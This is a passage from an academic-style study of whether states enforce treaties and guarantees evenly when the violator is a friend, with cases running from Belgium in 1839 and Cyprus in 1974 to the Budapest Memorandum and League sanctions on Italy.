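Thompson calls his version of the sanctioning problem the sanctioners' dilemma. He adds a political risk to the material burden of punishing a violator, because other states may suspect that the punisher is only pursuing its own interests.

His model has three players. A potential violator decides whether to comply. If it violates the agreement, a powerful state decides whether to sanction it. If the powerful state imposes sanctions, a state representing the rest of the international community decides whether to support or oppose them. Let *v* be what the powerful state loses by ignoring the violation, *m* what it loses materially by imposing sanctions, and *p* what it loses politically if the representative state opposes them. The powerful state will impose sanctions if *v* > *m* when they have support, but only if *v* > *m* + *p* when they face opposition.

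If *v* is 5, *m* is 2 and *p* is 4, the powerful state gains 3 by acting with support and loses 1 by acting against opposition. The other state therefore decides the outcome. Suppose it would lose 3 politically by supporting the sanctions and 1 by opposing them, because opposition would damage its relations with the powerful state. It will oppose them unless it gets something worth at least 2 in return. The powerful state can offer that much, since a deal worth slightly more than 2 would spare it the political loss of 4.

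In this model, the threat of sanctions deters a violation whenever the powerful state would really impose them and they would hurt the violator more than complying would. Because everyone knows one another's payoffs, the powerful state never imposes sanctions. Thompson concludes that the sanctions that researchers observe are mostly the difficult cases in which threats failed, and that they are a poor guide to how well enforcement works.

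He thinks institutions make support more likely. They can clarify an ambiguous rule, establish what the violator did, and help reveal the punisher's motives. A state that accepts the delays and public scrutiny of an international organisation is probably not using the violation as a pretext. Support can also reduce the material cost of punishment, as it did when other countries contributed money and goods to the American-led campaign to free Kuwait.

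The model has no separate variable for friendship, but friendship between the powerful state and the violator would reduce *v* and raise *m*. If the violator has many friends elsewhere, *p* will be higher too. On the other hand, a government that punishes its own ally is less likely to be suspected of using the rule to target enemies, so punishing an ally once could make later sanctions against rivals easier to defend. This may be the best liberal argument for enforcing a rule against a friend, though it applies only if the government expects to need other states' support again.

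### The European sanctions on Argentina

Lisa Martin's *Coercive Cooperation* (1992) tests some of these ideas on economic sanctions. She found that states cooperated much more when an international organisation was involved. This could be because states turn to organisations when they already agree, so she also studied individual cases, including the European Community's sanctions on Argentina during the Falklands War of 1982.

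Mearsheimer objects that cheating was not the problem in this case and that the deal was not difficult to strike. Keohane and Martin reply that some member states did worry that others would profit by trading with Argentina, and that the Community reduced this fear. They attach more importance to a link between the sanctions and members' contributions to the Community's budget, which gave Britain and its partners something to bargain over. They also deny that the deal was easy, since there were public protests in some countries and challenges to the government in others.

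States outside the Community responded more slowly. The United States supported Britain with sanctions only after fighting had broken out. Japan at first refused, and later took only minor steps. This fits Martin's argument, though Britain's European neighbours may also have had other reasons to help it. More generally, Drezner (2000) found that multilateral sanctions fail mainly because they are hard to enforce, and that coalitions without an international organisation tend to collapse as members break their promises.

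Martin is more convincing on whether the Community mattered. But we can learn little about impartiality from this case, because the members were helping a partner against an outsider. They might have behaved very differently if Britain had been the violator.

### Does good compliance show that enforcement is unnecessary?

States keep most of their agreements, and punishment is rare. From this, the managerial school, led by the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, concludes that enforcement matters little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, object that states may be signing undemanding treaties, which they can keep without enforcement.

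They measure a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model of two states that would otherwise set tariffs of 100%, two periods of punishment can support a tariff cut of 5%. Even permanent punishment can't support a cut of much more than 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits.

Arms control provides some evidence for the view of Downs and colleagues. The SALT II agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union limited launchers and bombers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50–70%. The later START agreement cut warheads by about 40% with little provision for enforcement, which seems to count against their argument. Downs and colleagues reply that the collapse of the Soviet system had already changed what Moscow would have done without a treaty. Their reply is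 reasonable, but it shows how much their measure depends on guesses about what would have happened otherwise.

Downs later examined fifty environmental agreements. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration, five were too vague to classify, and ten named specific penalties or procedures. The correlation between the depth of an agreement and the strength of its enforcement provisions was 0.74. This suggests that governments think demanding agreements need penalties, but it does not show that they apply those penalties, least of all to friendly states.

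Scholars of the managerial school argue that most violations are not deliberate. They occur because treaties are ambiguous, some governments lack the capacity to carry them out, and circumstances change. On this view, clearer rules, technical help and more openness will achieve more than sanctions, which mainly work against weak states and which only major powers can impose alone. Chayes and Chayes also warn that a government that retaliates against a violator may lose support it will need from that state later.

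Downs accepts that ambiguity and lack of capacity are common but doubts that they are always unintentional. Negotiators may leave a clause vague because they could not agree, and a government may underfund the office responsible for carrying out a treaty. Punishment may also be rare because the threat of it has worked, so its rarity does not prove that it is unnecessary. Thompson thinks the two schools exaggerate their differences, because institutions that provide information also make enforcement easier.

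Enforcement can become uneven because governments most fear losing a violator's future support when the violator is an ally. A government can treat an ally's breach as a technical problem that needs patience and advice, and a rival's similar breach as deliberate cheating.

### Where realists and institutionalists disagree

The table compares realism with the institutionalist version of liberalism. The Wilsonian version would predict action against every violator, while the version based on democracy or trade would often make the same prediction as realism when the violator is a friend.

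| Question | Realist prediction | Institutionalist prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Will guarantors act against a friend? | Only if the friend's violation threatens their own interests | Yes, if leniency would endanger an agreement worth more to them than the friendship |
| Are allies spared or pressed privately? | Spared, unless their conduct harms the patron | Pressed privately at first, with stronger penalties if that fails |
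| Can rules remove discretion? | No, since powerful states will bend or ignore a rule that hurts a friend | Partly, since shared evidence and fixed procedures make favouritism harder |
| Does a danger common to all change the calculation? | Only if each state feels threatened itself and cannot leave the work to others | Yes, because it makes the agreement more valuable |

A written promise to act against friends does not settle the first question. Ruggie recalls that Senator Robert Taft voted against the North Atlantic Treaty partly because it obliged the United States to defend a member even if "the aggressor may be another member of the pact". Taft took the promise seriously, but a realist would want to see what the other members did when one member attacked another.

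Private pressure is hard to interpret because both institutionalists and realists allow for it. When it fails, though, institutionalists expect a government that values the agreement to impose a penalty that hurts the violator, while realists expect it to drop the matter unless the violation harms its own interests.

How well a rule is enforced depends largely on who can stop a penalty. If penalties applied automatically, the violator's friends would have to protect it openly, though institutionalists do not think a rule can make a powerful state act against its will.

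Liberals and realists can agree that a common danger matters, but they disagree about how much. Keohane and Martin cite Duncan Snidal's finding that relative gains have little effect when cooperation offers large absolute gains or involves more than two states. If the agreement in the repeated-game example were worth 2 a year instead of 1, its future would be worth 18. The same 20-point rise in the chance of collapse would then mean an expected loss of 3.6, so the government would punish even an ally if doing so meant losing 3. Realists reply that danger also makes allies more valuable, so the loss from punishing one may rise too. If it rose from 3 to 4, the government would spare the ally.

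## Guarantee treaties and alliances: whether promises hold when the violator is a friend

Guarantees are a good test of whether governments will act against a friend, because they apply to any violator. But the evidence is limited, because guarantors have seldom faced a violation by a close friend. The clearest case is Cyprus in 1974.

### Belgium

In the Treaty of London of 19 April 1839, Austria, Britain, France, Prussia and Russia guaranteed the independence and permanent neutrality of Belgium, which had broken away from the Netherlands in 1830. The British prime minister Lord Derby told the House of Lords in 1867 that this guarantee bound each power "individually and separately", according to Hansard, the official record of the British Parliament. Britain went to war over the guarantee in 1914, and Hansard printed a translation of the relevant articles the next day (Hansard 1914).

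The same five powers had already disagreed about enforcing an earlier version. In 1831 they guaranteed terms of separation that the Dutch king did not accept, and he kept his troops in the citadel of Antwerp. Belgium asked for help in 1832. Derby recalled in a second Hansard debate that Prussia, Russia and Austria declined to use force, while Britain and France sent ships and troops. The Dutch king was married to the Prussian king's sister, and his heir to the tsar's sister. These ties may have made Prussia and Russia lenient, but all three eastern powers also disliked helping a state that had begun with a revolution.

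The guarantee was next in danger in 1870, when France and Prussia went to war on either side of Belgium. Hansard records that William Gladstone's government made both countries the same proposal on 30 July. *Germany and the Neutrality of Belgium*, a law journal comment from 1914, dates the resulting treaties to 9 August for Prussia and 11 August for France. In the texts printed in The London Gazette, Britain promised to help Prussia defend Belgium if French armies violated Belgian neutrality, and made France the matching promise against Prussia and its allies.

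Britain promised only to defend Belgium, not to join the wider war. According to Hansard, a member of Parliament named Osborne complained that this was fighting on "the homœopathic principle", because a violator would not confine its attacks to Belgium. Neither side tested the promise, and the French army surrendered at Sedan, near the Belgian border, without trying to escape through Belgium.

The 1870 treaties are the best example of a government preparing to enforce a guarantee evenly. But Britain was not allied with France or Prussia and did not want either to control the Belgian coast, so it had little reason to favour one over the other. Gladstone also rejected the view that a guarantee binds a state whatever its situation when the time comes to act, in a speech reproduced on The Lonsdale Battalion, a regimental history site.

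Britain's attitude to Belgian neutrality changed as its relations with France and Germany changed. In 1887, when Britain was on poor terms with France and another Franco-German war seemed possible, The Standard, a newspaper close to Lord Salisbury's government, argued that Britain could let German troops cross Belgium if they left afterwards. It is uncertain whether Salisbury encouraged the article.

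By 1908 Britain had settled its main colonial disputes with France and saw Germany as its chief rival. Sir Charles Hardinge, the senior official at the Foreign Office, then wrote a minute, published in the official collection *British Documents on the Origins of the War*. He accepted that Britain had an obligation to Belgium, but thought that whether it acted would depend on its policy at the time. He doubted that Britain or Russia would act if France violated Belgian neutrality in a war against Germany, but thought they probably would if Germany violated it.

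Hardinge's minute is unusually direct evidence that a government might treat the same violation differently depending on who committed it. It was only a prediction, though, and French leaders were less confident that Britain would excuse them. *‘Are We Ready?’* (Draper, 2019) describes how the French commander Joseph Joffre wanted to enter Belgium before Germany did. His government refused because it expected Britain to withhold the troops it might otherwise send to help France. The navy minister, Théophile Delcassé, suggested that Britain might be persuaded to drop its scruples, but the government rejected this too. In February 1912 Joffre proposed seeking an understanding with London and Brussels before a French attack, again without success.

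British warnings to France were informal. *Marshal Joffre's Memoirs*, a 1932 newspaper article in Papers Past, reports that Colonel Repington, a military journalist, warned the French in 1906 not to let Germany lure them into a trap, and that Lord Esher repeated the warning in 1911. According to Draper, when the French said they might have to move first, Foreign Secretary Edward Grey refused to say what Britain would do.

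In 1870 Britain threatened to fight France if it entered Belgium. By 1912 France mainly feared that, if it did so, Britain would stay out of a war with Germany. This penalty was milder, but it may have worked better because France needed British help. If so, Britain deterred a friend without punishing it, and a list of past sanctions would not include the case.

In 1914 Grey again asked both sides for a promise. He told Parliament on 3 August that he had telegraphed Paris and Berlin at the same time and in similar terms, according to the text of his speech on The Lonsdale Battalion site. France promised to respect Belgian neutrality unless another power violated it. The German foreign secretary worried that any answer would reveal part of Germany's war plan, according to a British telegram in The Lonsdale Battalion's *A Popular History of The Great War*.

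The British Cabinet still did not treat the guarantee as automatic. On 29 July it decided that defending Belgium was more a question of policy than of legal obligation. On 2 August ministers agreed that a "substantial" violation would force Britain to act, which suggests some would have tolerated a short march through a corner of the country. Belgium did not know which neighbour might invade, and Draper notes that it positioned its army to face every border. Germany invaded on 4 August, and Britain declared war that night.

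David Lloyd George, then chancellor of the exchequer, claimed in a speech printed in The Lonsdale Battalion's *Great Speeches of the War* that Britain was protecting Belgium against Germany exactly as it had protected Belgium against France in 1870. Britain did ask both countries in both years to promise to respect Belgian neutrality. But in 1914 the violator was a rival that might have defeated France and dominated western Europe, so Britain had strong reasons to fight even without the treaty.

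The other guarantors also acted in line with their alliances. France and Russia were already at war with Germany. Austria-Hungary had inherited the same duty to protect Belgium, but it was Germany's ally and declared war on Belgium in late August.

### Luxembourg

France and Prussia nearly went to war over Luxembourg in 1867. Napoleon III wanted to buy it from the Dutch king, who was also its grand duke, but Prussia had a garrison in its fortress. At a conference in London, Prussia agreed to withdraw if the powers demolished the fortress and made Luxembourg neutral.

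The British foreign secretary, Lord Stanley, drafted a promise to "respect" Luxembourg's neutrality. The Prussian representative said he hoped for a stronger commitment, like the guarantee Belgium had, so the negotiators added that Luxembourg's neutrality was under the "collective guarantee" of all the signatories except Belgium, which was itself neutral.

Within weeks Derby, Stanley's father, told the Lords that this wording required very little of Britain. He argued that the guarantors had to act together, so none had to act alone. France and Prussia were the only powers likely to violate Luxembourg's neutrality, and both were guarantors. If either did so, it would refuse to act against itself, and the others would have no obligation to respond. On this reading, a guarantor that broke the treaty had something like the veto of a permanent member of the Security Council.

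Lord Houghton objected that the treaty would then fail in the situation the powers had written it for. A critic in the Commons had already mocked an earlier proposal for a collective guarantee on similar grounds. According to Hansard, he said it would have required the powers to defend Luxembourg only against some small outside power or perhaps the emperor of China.

Derby's best evidence was a pair of treaties from 1856. On 30 March, Britain, Austria, France, Prussia, Russia and Sardinia guaranteed Ottoman independence "in common". About two weeks later, Britain, Austria and France signed another treaty guaranteeing it "jointly and severally". Derby argued that the second treaty would have been unnecessary if the first had already bound each signatory separately. He also asked what the other guarantors were supposed to do if France and Prussia entered Luxembourg at the same time, and pointed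 out that Britain could not send a large enough army to the Continent to protect it.

His reading of the words is plausible, but the Prussian request makes it doubtful that everyone at the conference understood them that way. Derby himself took a softer line when he answered Houghton in July. The Spectator noted that he now claimed only that Britain had no "technical" duty to act, and did not deny that honour might require it to join others who acted. In the same debate, Lord Russell said that Derby's earlier explanations had caused resentment in Prussia, where people commonly said it was no use signing a treaty with England.

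Derby's reading mattered in 1914. Germany occupied Luxembourg on 2 August, two days before it invaded Belgium, but Britain did not go to war over Luxembourg. The Lonsdale Battalion reproduces Grey's account, in which he had Britain's liability examined and concluded that Luxembourg had only a collective guarantee.

Britain responded very differently to Germany's violations in Luxembourg and Belgium, although they were only two days apart and Britain's relationship with Germany had not changed in between. Belgium had a coast facing England and a more strongly worded guarantee, while Luxembourg was small and inland. The comparison can't separate the effect of the wording from that of the lower stakes, but it does show that rivalry with the violator is not enough by itself to make a state enforce a guarantee.

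### Locarno and the Rhineland

The treaty signed after the Locarno conference of 1925 was meant to protect a border against violation by either side. Germany, France and Belgium agreed not to attack one another, and Germany accepted that it could not station troops or build fortifications in the Rhineland, its territory along the French and Belgian borders. Britain and Italy agreed to help whichever side was the victim. The signatories promised to uphold the settlement "collectively and severally", which avoided the Luxembourg problem by binding each of them individually as well as together.

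A victim would normally complain to the Council of the League of Nations, and the other signatories had to help it once the Council found a violation. If the violation was flagrant, they had to help at once, but each first had to satisfy itself that the violation was unprovoked aggression and that immediate action was necessary. An attack across the border or an assembly of troops in the Rhineland could make it necessary. A guarantor that didn't want to act could therefore deny that the case was urgent and wait for the Council.

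Treating both sides evenly also made the guarantee harder to carry out. Britain could hardly plan with the French army for a war against Germany while claiming to be equally ready to defend Germany against France. Planning with both countries would have meant preparing for two opposite wars and possibly revealing each side's plans to the other. Allies avoid this difficulty because they usually know whom they expect to fight.

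On 7 March 1936 Germany sent troops into the Rhineland. Hitler said France had already broken the Locarno treaty by allying with the Soviet Union. The League Council found Germany in breach on 19 March, but no signatory used force. France did not want to act alone, and its foreign minister, Pierre-Étienne Flandin, asked Britain to support sanctions. According to Flandin's later account, Prime Minister Stanley Baldwin replied that Britain could not accept even one chance in a hundred of war. Britain instead renewed its promise to defend France and Belgium and held limited staff talks with them in April.

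Friendship does not explain the British decision, since Germany was not an ally and Britain had begun rearming partly because of it. Fear of war mattered more, as French commanders overestimated the German force and British ministers thought their own country unready to fight. Many British politicians also considered the restrictions on the Rhineland unfair and saw little harm in Germany moving troops within its own borders. Germany's strength and the apparently low stakes therefore both protected it, but its later attacks showed that Britain and France had badly underestimated the stakes.

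For Italy, the relationship with the violator may have mattered more. Britain and France were among the states applying League sanctions to Italy for invading Ethiopia. In February 1936 Mussolini assured the German ambassador that Italy would not join in action against Germany over Locarno. He was moving closer to Germany, but he was also angry at the states that wanted his help.

Butler's *Belgium Deserts its Wife* traces how Belgium gave up its alliance with France in 1936. By the following year, Belgium had arranged for the other powers to keep protecting it without having to protect them in return. It was trying to stay out of other countries' wars, whereas Claude's argument about collective security suggests that a small state that had lost faith in the system would look for a stronger protector.

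Britain did not immediately give up on a general settlement. The UK Cabinet's *Position of Belgium and the Proposed Five-Power Conference* (1936) shows that the foreign secretary was still discussing Belgium's place in one with the Belgian prime minister that November. Germany invaded Belgium again in May 1940.

The guarantors of the Locarno treaty promised to treat France and Germany evenly, but the treaty's only major test was whether they would resist Germany. They never had to decide whether to help Germany against France.

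### Cyprus

When Cyprus became independent in 1960, Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed its independence, territorial integrity and constitution. The settlement ruled out union with Greece and partition. If anyone broke it, the guarantors had to consult one another. If they could not agree on joint action, each reserved the right to act alone, but only to restore the arrangements of 1960. The treaty gave a single guarantor more freedom than Derby's collective guarantee did. It did not clearly permit a guarantor to use force, and lawyers still disagree about whether it did.

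American pressure on Turkey, a close ally, stopped an earlier intervention in Cyprus. In June 1964, during fighting between Greek and Turkish Cypriots, President Lyndon Johnson wrote privately to the Turkish prime minister, İsmet İnönü. He warned that NATO members might not feel bound to defend Turkey if its invasion drew in the Soviet Union, and that Turkey could not use American-supplied weapons to invade. Turkey called off the invasion but remained bitter about the letter for years.

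Ten years later two of the guarantors broke the settlement within a week. On 15 July 1974 Greece's military rulers backed a coup against the Cypriot president, Archbishop Makarios. Turkey asked Britain to intervene with it, but Britain declined. Turkey invaded on 20 July, with a reasonable case that Greece had broken the treaty first. The coup government and the Greek dictatorship both collapsed within days. But in August Turkey began a second offensive and took control of more than a third of the island, which was hard to reconcile with a right to act only to restore the constitution.

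Britain, the only guarantor that had not broken the settlement, did little to stop either side, even though it had troops and air bases on Cyprus. It did send fighter aircraft in July and threatened to help UN soldiers if Turkish forces attacked them at Nicosia airport. Before the second offensive, Foreign Secretary James Callaghan wanted American support for a firmer military warning to Turkey, but Secretary of State Henry Kissinger would not provide it. A parliamentary committee concluded in 1976 that Britain had the legal right, the moral duty and the military means to intervene.

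Both violators were NATO allies of Britain, so this case is a much better test of how friendship affects enforcement than Belgium or the Rhineland. Friendship probably helped restrain Britain, but so did the danger of fighting a large Turkish force without American help. The treaty also made it easier to do nothing, because it gave each guarantor a right to act without clearly creating a duty to do so.

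The United States was not a guarantor of Cyprus, but it punished Turkey more severely than Britain did. Congress decided that Turkey had broken American legal restrictions on the use of weapons supplied by the United States, and it stopped arms sales and military aid from 5 February 1975. President Gerald Ford and Kissinger opposed the embargo. In July, after the House of Representatives refused to ease it, Turkey halted operations at American installations, including stations that gathered intelligence on the Soviet Union. Congress relaxed the embargo that October and allowed it to end in September 1978, although Turkish troops were still in Cyprus.

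The embargo comes close to the strongest evidence one could expect against the realist account. The United States punished a valuable ally, lost the use of important military facilities, and kept some restrictions in place for three more years. The embargo is hard to explain as a calculation about national security, because the officials most responsible for American security interests opposed it. Their opposition weakens the reply a realist could make, that the invasion harmed those interests by bringing two NATO members close to war.

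Domestic politics better explains the embargo on Turkey. After Vietnam and Watergate, many members of Congress wanted more control over foreign policy, and Greek-American groups lobbied for the embargo. These groups resembled the compliance constituencies that Kahler describes, although they cared about Cyprus rather than even enforcement in general. Cyprus was also close to Greece, another American ally, so friendship with the United States did not favour only the violator.

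Congress imposed no comparable embargo on Indonesia, another friendly government, after it invaded East Timor in December 1975, also with American-supplied weapons. East Timor had no similarly influential group of supporters in the United States. The two cases suggest that a government can punish a friendly state, but may do so because the victim has influential supporters in the punishing country.

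### The Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union collapsed, Ukraine was left with a large number of nuclear weapons on its territory. In 1994 it agreed to give them up and join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. In return Russia, Britain and the United States signed the Budapest Memorandum on 5 December. They promised to:

- respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders
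- refrain from using or threatening force against it, except in self-defence or otherwise in accordance with the UN Charter
- refrain from economic coercion intended to make it serve their interests
- seek immediate help from the Security Council if it became the victim of aggression involving nuclear weapons
- refrain from using nuclear weapons against it, with an exception for an attack by Ukraine in association with a nuclear-armed state
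- consult if questions arose about these commitments.

None of the memorandum's signatories promised to fight for Ukraine or to punish another signatory that attacked it. American negotiators insisted on the English word "assurances" because they thought "guarantees" implied a military commitment like NATO's. The Ukrainian and Russian texts use a word closer to "guarantees", which helps explain why many Ukrainians expected more. The memorandum resembles Stanley's first draft for Luxembourg, in which each power promised to respect neutrality but not to defend it. It is not a guarantee in the sense used for Belgium or Locarno.

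The legal status of Ukraine's 1994 Budapest Memorandum was uncertain. Belarus received similar assurances that year and later complained that American sanctions violated their ban on economic coercion. The United States replied in 2013 that its memorandum with Belarus was not legally binding, but that it took the political commitments seriously. It also denied that its sanctions were meant to gain it an advantage.

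Russia broke the Budapest Memorandum in 2014 by seizing Crimea and sending forces into eastern Ukraine. President Vladimir Putin argued that a revolution had created a new Ukrainian state to which Russia had made no such promise. By that reasoning, almost any violator could escape its obligations to a country whose government had changed. On 5 March, American, British and Ukrainian ministers met in Paris to consult, but Russia's foreign minister would not join them.

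The United States and Britain kept their own promise to consult, and went further by training Ukrainian soldiers and, along with the EU, imposing sanctions. But President Barack Obama refused to supply lethal weapons. He told The Atlantic in 2016 that Russia could dominate Ukraine militarily whatever the United States did, and he thought Ukraine mattered much more to Russia than to the United States. Russia was not a friend, so its strength and the lower stakes for the United States more likely explain the limited response.

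When Russia launched its full-scale invasion in 2022, the United States and Britain imposed much harsher sanctions than in 2014 and sent large quantities of weapons. They still refused to send troops to fight, because they feared a war with a nuclear-armed state. The main changes since 2014 were the scale of the attack and the danger that governments saw in letting it succeed, since the violator and the text of the Budapest Memorandum were the same.

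The memorandum therefore offers little evidence of how Britain and the United States would treat a friendly violator, though it does show that states sometimes do more than they promised when the violator is a rival.

### How often allies keep their promises

Researchers have studied alliances much more systematically than guarantees, but their estimates of reliability differ widely.

| Study | Wars | What counts as reliable | Result |
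|---|---|---|---:|
| Sabrosky (1980) | 1816–1965 | The ally fought beside its partner | About 27% |
| Leeds and colleagues (2000) | 1816–1944 | The ally did what its treaty required | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018) | 1816–2003 | The ally did what its treaty required, using updated data | 50% |

The political scientist Alan Sabrosky found that allies stayed out of their partners' wars about 61% of the time and fought on the opposing side about 12% of the time, but many of these allies had never promised to fight in those wars. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell, 2000) points out that treaties often apply only to particular enemies or regions, and that some do not require fighting at all. With these limits taken into account, the estimate of how often allies kept their promises rose to 74.5%.

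Suppose that ten states each have an ally at war. Three had promised to fight and did, four had promised only to stay neutral and did, one had promised help against a different enemy, and two had promised to fight but stayed out. Counting the states that fought gives a reliability of 30%. Counting the states that kept their word, and leaving out the one whose promise did not apply, gives seven out of nine, or 78%, for the same behaviour.

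Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war*, revised the data and added wars up to 2003. They found that states kept 66% of their commitments before 1945 but only 22% afterwards. The overall rate was 50%, which implies that nearly two thirds of the cases came from the earlier period. Even the pre-1945 rate is below the previous estimate of 74.5%, so adding recent wars does not explain the whole difference. They also found low rates for defence pacts (41%) and non-aggression pacts (37%).

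The fall after 1945 does not necessarily mean governments became less trustworthy. When one member of a large alliance goes to war and the others stay out, that war can add many broken promises to the data. Alliances can also prevent the wars that would test them. FFI, Norway's defence research establishment, notes in a 2023 report that alliances are often meant both to deter an attack and to help win a war if deterrence fails. An attacker is more likely to choose a victim whose allies look unreliable, and strong alliances that nobody challenges do not appear in the figures as promises kept.

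Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, started from an estimate that states keep their alliance commitments in war about 75% of the time, and examined why they break the others. She found violations more likely when a state's power or political institutions had changed since it signed. Major powers and non-democracies were also more likely to break their commitments, in her view because they lose less by it. Her results help predict whether a state will help its ally, but not whether it would punish that ally for attacking someone else.

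These studies measure whether states keep their promises to allies, not whether they enforce agreements evenly. A state can honour every alliance and still favour its friends, and it may even have to be a less reliable ally to be more even-handed. In 1982 the United States had mutual defence commitments with both Britain, through NATO, and Argentina, through the Rio Treaty. NATO's commitment did not cover the Falkland Islands, which lie outside its treaty area, but the United States still supported Britain after Argentina invaded them. Argentina and its supporters could call this a betrayal of the Rio Treaty, while Washington could answer that the treaty did not protect a member that had attacked first. To measure whether enforcement is even, researchers would have to record whether a state helped its ally, which side broke the rule, and how close the state was to each side.

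## Collective penalties: the League of Nations, Korea and Suez

Members of the League of Nations, founded in 1920, went further than allies do by promising to act together against any member that went to war in breach of the League's rules. The League and its successor, the United Nations, are therefore the fairest test of the Wilsonian claim that all states will unite against an aggressor.

### Article 16

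On paper, Article 16 of the League's founding treaty, the Covenant, came close to imposing an automatic penalty. Members had to take their disputes to arbitration, a court or the League Council before they could fight over them. According to *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*, published by the US Office of the Historian, a member that went to war in breach of these rules had committed an act of war against all the others. The other members promised to cut off all trade and financial relations with it immediately, to stop non-members from dealing with it, and to help one another with the resulting losses. The Council, on which the great powers had permanent seats, would recommend what armed forces each member should contribute, and could expel the violator.

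The members soon weakened this promise. In October 1921 the League Assembly, in which every member had a vote, proposed amendments to Article 16 and recommended that members follow a set of resolutions until the amendments came into force. The main amendments never did. Papers Past's *Economic Sanctions*, a 1935 newspaper article, reprints the resolutions. Each member had "to decide for itself whether a breach of the Covenant has been committed". The Council could only give its opinion and recommend a date for starting economic pressure. This pressure would come before force and increase in stages, and some members could start later if this reduced their losses.

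A member that recognised a breach still had a duty to respond, but a government that wanted to spare a friend could now decide that no breach had occurred. E-International Relations' *The Manchurian and Abyssinian Crises and the Failure of Collective Security* traces this weakness to the Covenant's drafters, who tried to combine internationalist ideals with each nation's freedom of action.

### Corfu, 1923

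In August 1923 gunmen who were never identified killed Enrico Tellini, an Italian general helping to mark the border between Greece and Albania. Most accounts place the murder in Greece, though the Hoover Institution places it in Albania. Benito Mussolini, Italy's new leader, demanded that Greece pay 50 million lire and perform a series of humiliating ceremonies. When Greece rejected some of his terms, the Italian navy bombarded the Greek island of Corfu, killing more than a dozen civilians, and landed troops.

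Greece appealed to the League. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *From August 23 to September 23* (1923), Italy denied that it had committed an act of war and wanted the Conference of Ambassadors, a body of the wartime Allies that had appointed Tellini's commission, to deal with the matter first. Britain at first preferred the League. France wanted Italian support in Europe, and that January it had joined Belgium in occupying the Ruhr, a German industrial region, without the League's approval. French troops were still there. The historian Mark Phelan describes how Mussolini pointed out the similarity and Britain and France then agreed to leave the dispute to the Conference.

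The Conference awarded Italy the 50 million lire, which Greece, the victim, had to pay. Italy left Corfu on 27 September under strong pressure from France and especially Britain, so its former allies did restrain it. They spared Italy partly out of friendship, but France also feared a precedent that others could use against it, which is a different motive from sparing a violator because it is friendly, strong or harmless.

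South Africa and the Scandinavian countries denounced Italy in the Assembly. The Irish delegate was more careful. Ireland was distant and had no alliance to protect, but Phelan explains that it could not risk offending a government that could interfere with Irish pilgrims and with the Irish community in Rome.

Two years later Greece was the violator. Its troops invaded Bulgaria in October 1925 after a border shooting, and the Council told them to leave. Greece withdrew within days and later paid compensation. It was much weaker than Italy, no great power was willing to shield it, and its invasion didn't draw awkward attention to anything France was doing.

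### Manchuria, 1931–1933

In September 1931 Japanese officers blew up a stretch of railway in Manchuria, in north-eastern China, and blamed the Chinese. The Japanese army used the explosion as a pretext to conquer the region and set up a dependent state there called Manchukuo. The League sent a commission under Britain's Lord Lytton, which took about a year to report. On 24 February 1933 the Assembly found against Japan. As the Office of the Historian records, only Japan voted against the resolution, and its vote did not count. The members agreed not to recognise Manchukuo, and a month later Japan announced that it would leave the League.

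The League imposed no sanctions on Japan. Neither Japan nor China had declared war, and the Assembly avoided finding that Japan had "resorted to war", the condition for applying Article 16. Britain stopped arms exports to both countries for about two weeks in 1933, but Japan could make its own weapons far more easily than China could.

Japan's strength explains this leniency better than friendship does. Britain's alliance with Japan had ended in 1923, and Japan threatened British trade and colonies in Asia, although some British politicians sympathised with its complaints about disorder in China. Japan had the most powerful navy in the region, the depression had left European governments short of money, and the United States and the Soviet Union, the two great powers best placed to put pressure on Japan, were outside the League.

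### Abyssinia, 1935–1936

Italy invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935. Six months earlier, Britain, France and Italy had met in the Italian town of Stresa and agreed to oppose German breaches of the peace settlement, forming what became known as the Stresa front. French and Italian generals had also discussed fighting Germany together. Britain and France, the states the League most relied on for enforcement, therefore had good reason to keep Italy as a partner.

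The League nevertheless acted faster than it had against Japan. The Council found Italy in breach on 7 October, and three days later the Assembly agreed, with only Italy, Austria and Hungary dissenting. *Documents Relating to the Italo-Ethiopian Conflict* (1936), from Canada's Secretary of State for External Affairs, reproduces the debate. Albania refused to support sanctions because it had an alliance with Italy and depended on Italian trade. Ecuador's delegate spoke of his country's long attachment to Italy but voted against Italy. Peru, where many Italians lived, did the same and eventually passed laws to enforce the sanctions. Its import ban, however, covered only goods that left Italy after 20 February 1936.

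By the end of January 1936 most League members had joined in:

| Measure | Governments that accepted it | Governments that reported it in force |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ban on arms exports to Italy | 52 | 50 |
| Ban on loans and credit | 52 | 48 |
| Ban on imports from Italy | 50 | 44 |
| Ban on exporting certain raw materials to Italy | 51 | 47 |

Such broad participation is the best evidence in the League's history for the Wilsonian claim. According to Baer (2009), in *Sanctions and Security*, members also thought limited sanctions had a fair chance of success. The import ban was meant to deprive Italy of the foreign currency it needed to pay for the war. Strang (2024), in *Collective failure*, estimates that this would have taken about a year, but Italy took the Ethiopian capital in seven months.

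Britain reluctantly led the push for sanctions against Italy. Smith's *Great Britain and the Abyssinian Crisis, 1935-1936* uses Cabinet papers to argue that the League would probably not have imposed them without Britain. British officials had concluded in June 1935 that no vital British interest required them to stop Italy from conquering Ethiopia. Strang finds that the government acted mainly because voters strongly supported the League and ministers expected a crushing defeat at the coming election if they did nothing. Domestic politics pushed Britain to punish a state its diplomats wanted to keep as a friend, as it did the United States with the 1975 arms embargo on Turkey.

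Bolivia's delegate welcomed the sanctions but complained of "two weights and two measures". Paraguay had rejected the Assembly's recommendations and continued its war against Bolivia. The League had asked members to keep an arms embargo on Paraguay alone, but they had not applied the economic penalties in Article 16. The delegate blamed the indifference of some European powers to distant conflicts that did not affect their interests. Paraguay was neither strong nor close to these powers, so its case is an example of a violator escaping the full penalty because its war threatened few other states.

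#### Oil and the Suez Canal

The ban on raw materials had large gaps. Winston Churchill, quoted in Together We Learn's *A History of Early Twentieth Century Ethiopia*, observed that it covered aluminium, almost the only metal Italy produced in surplus. It also covered scrap iron and iron ore but not pig iron or steel billets, which Italian industry used much more.

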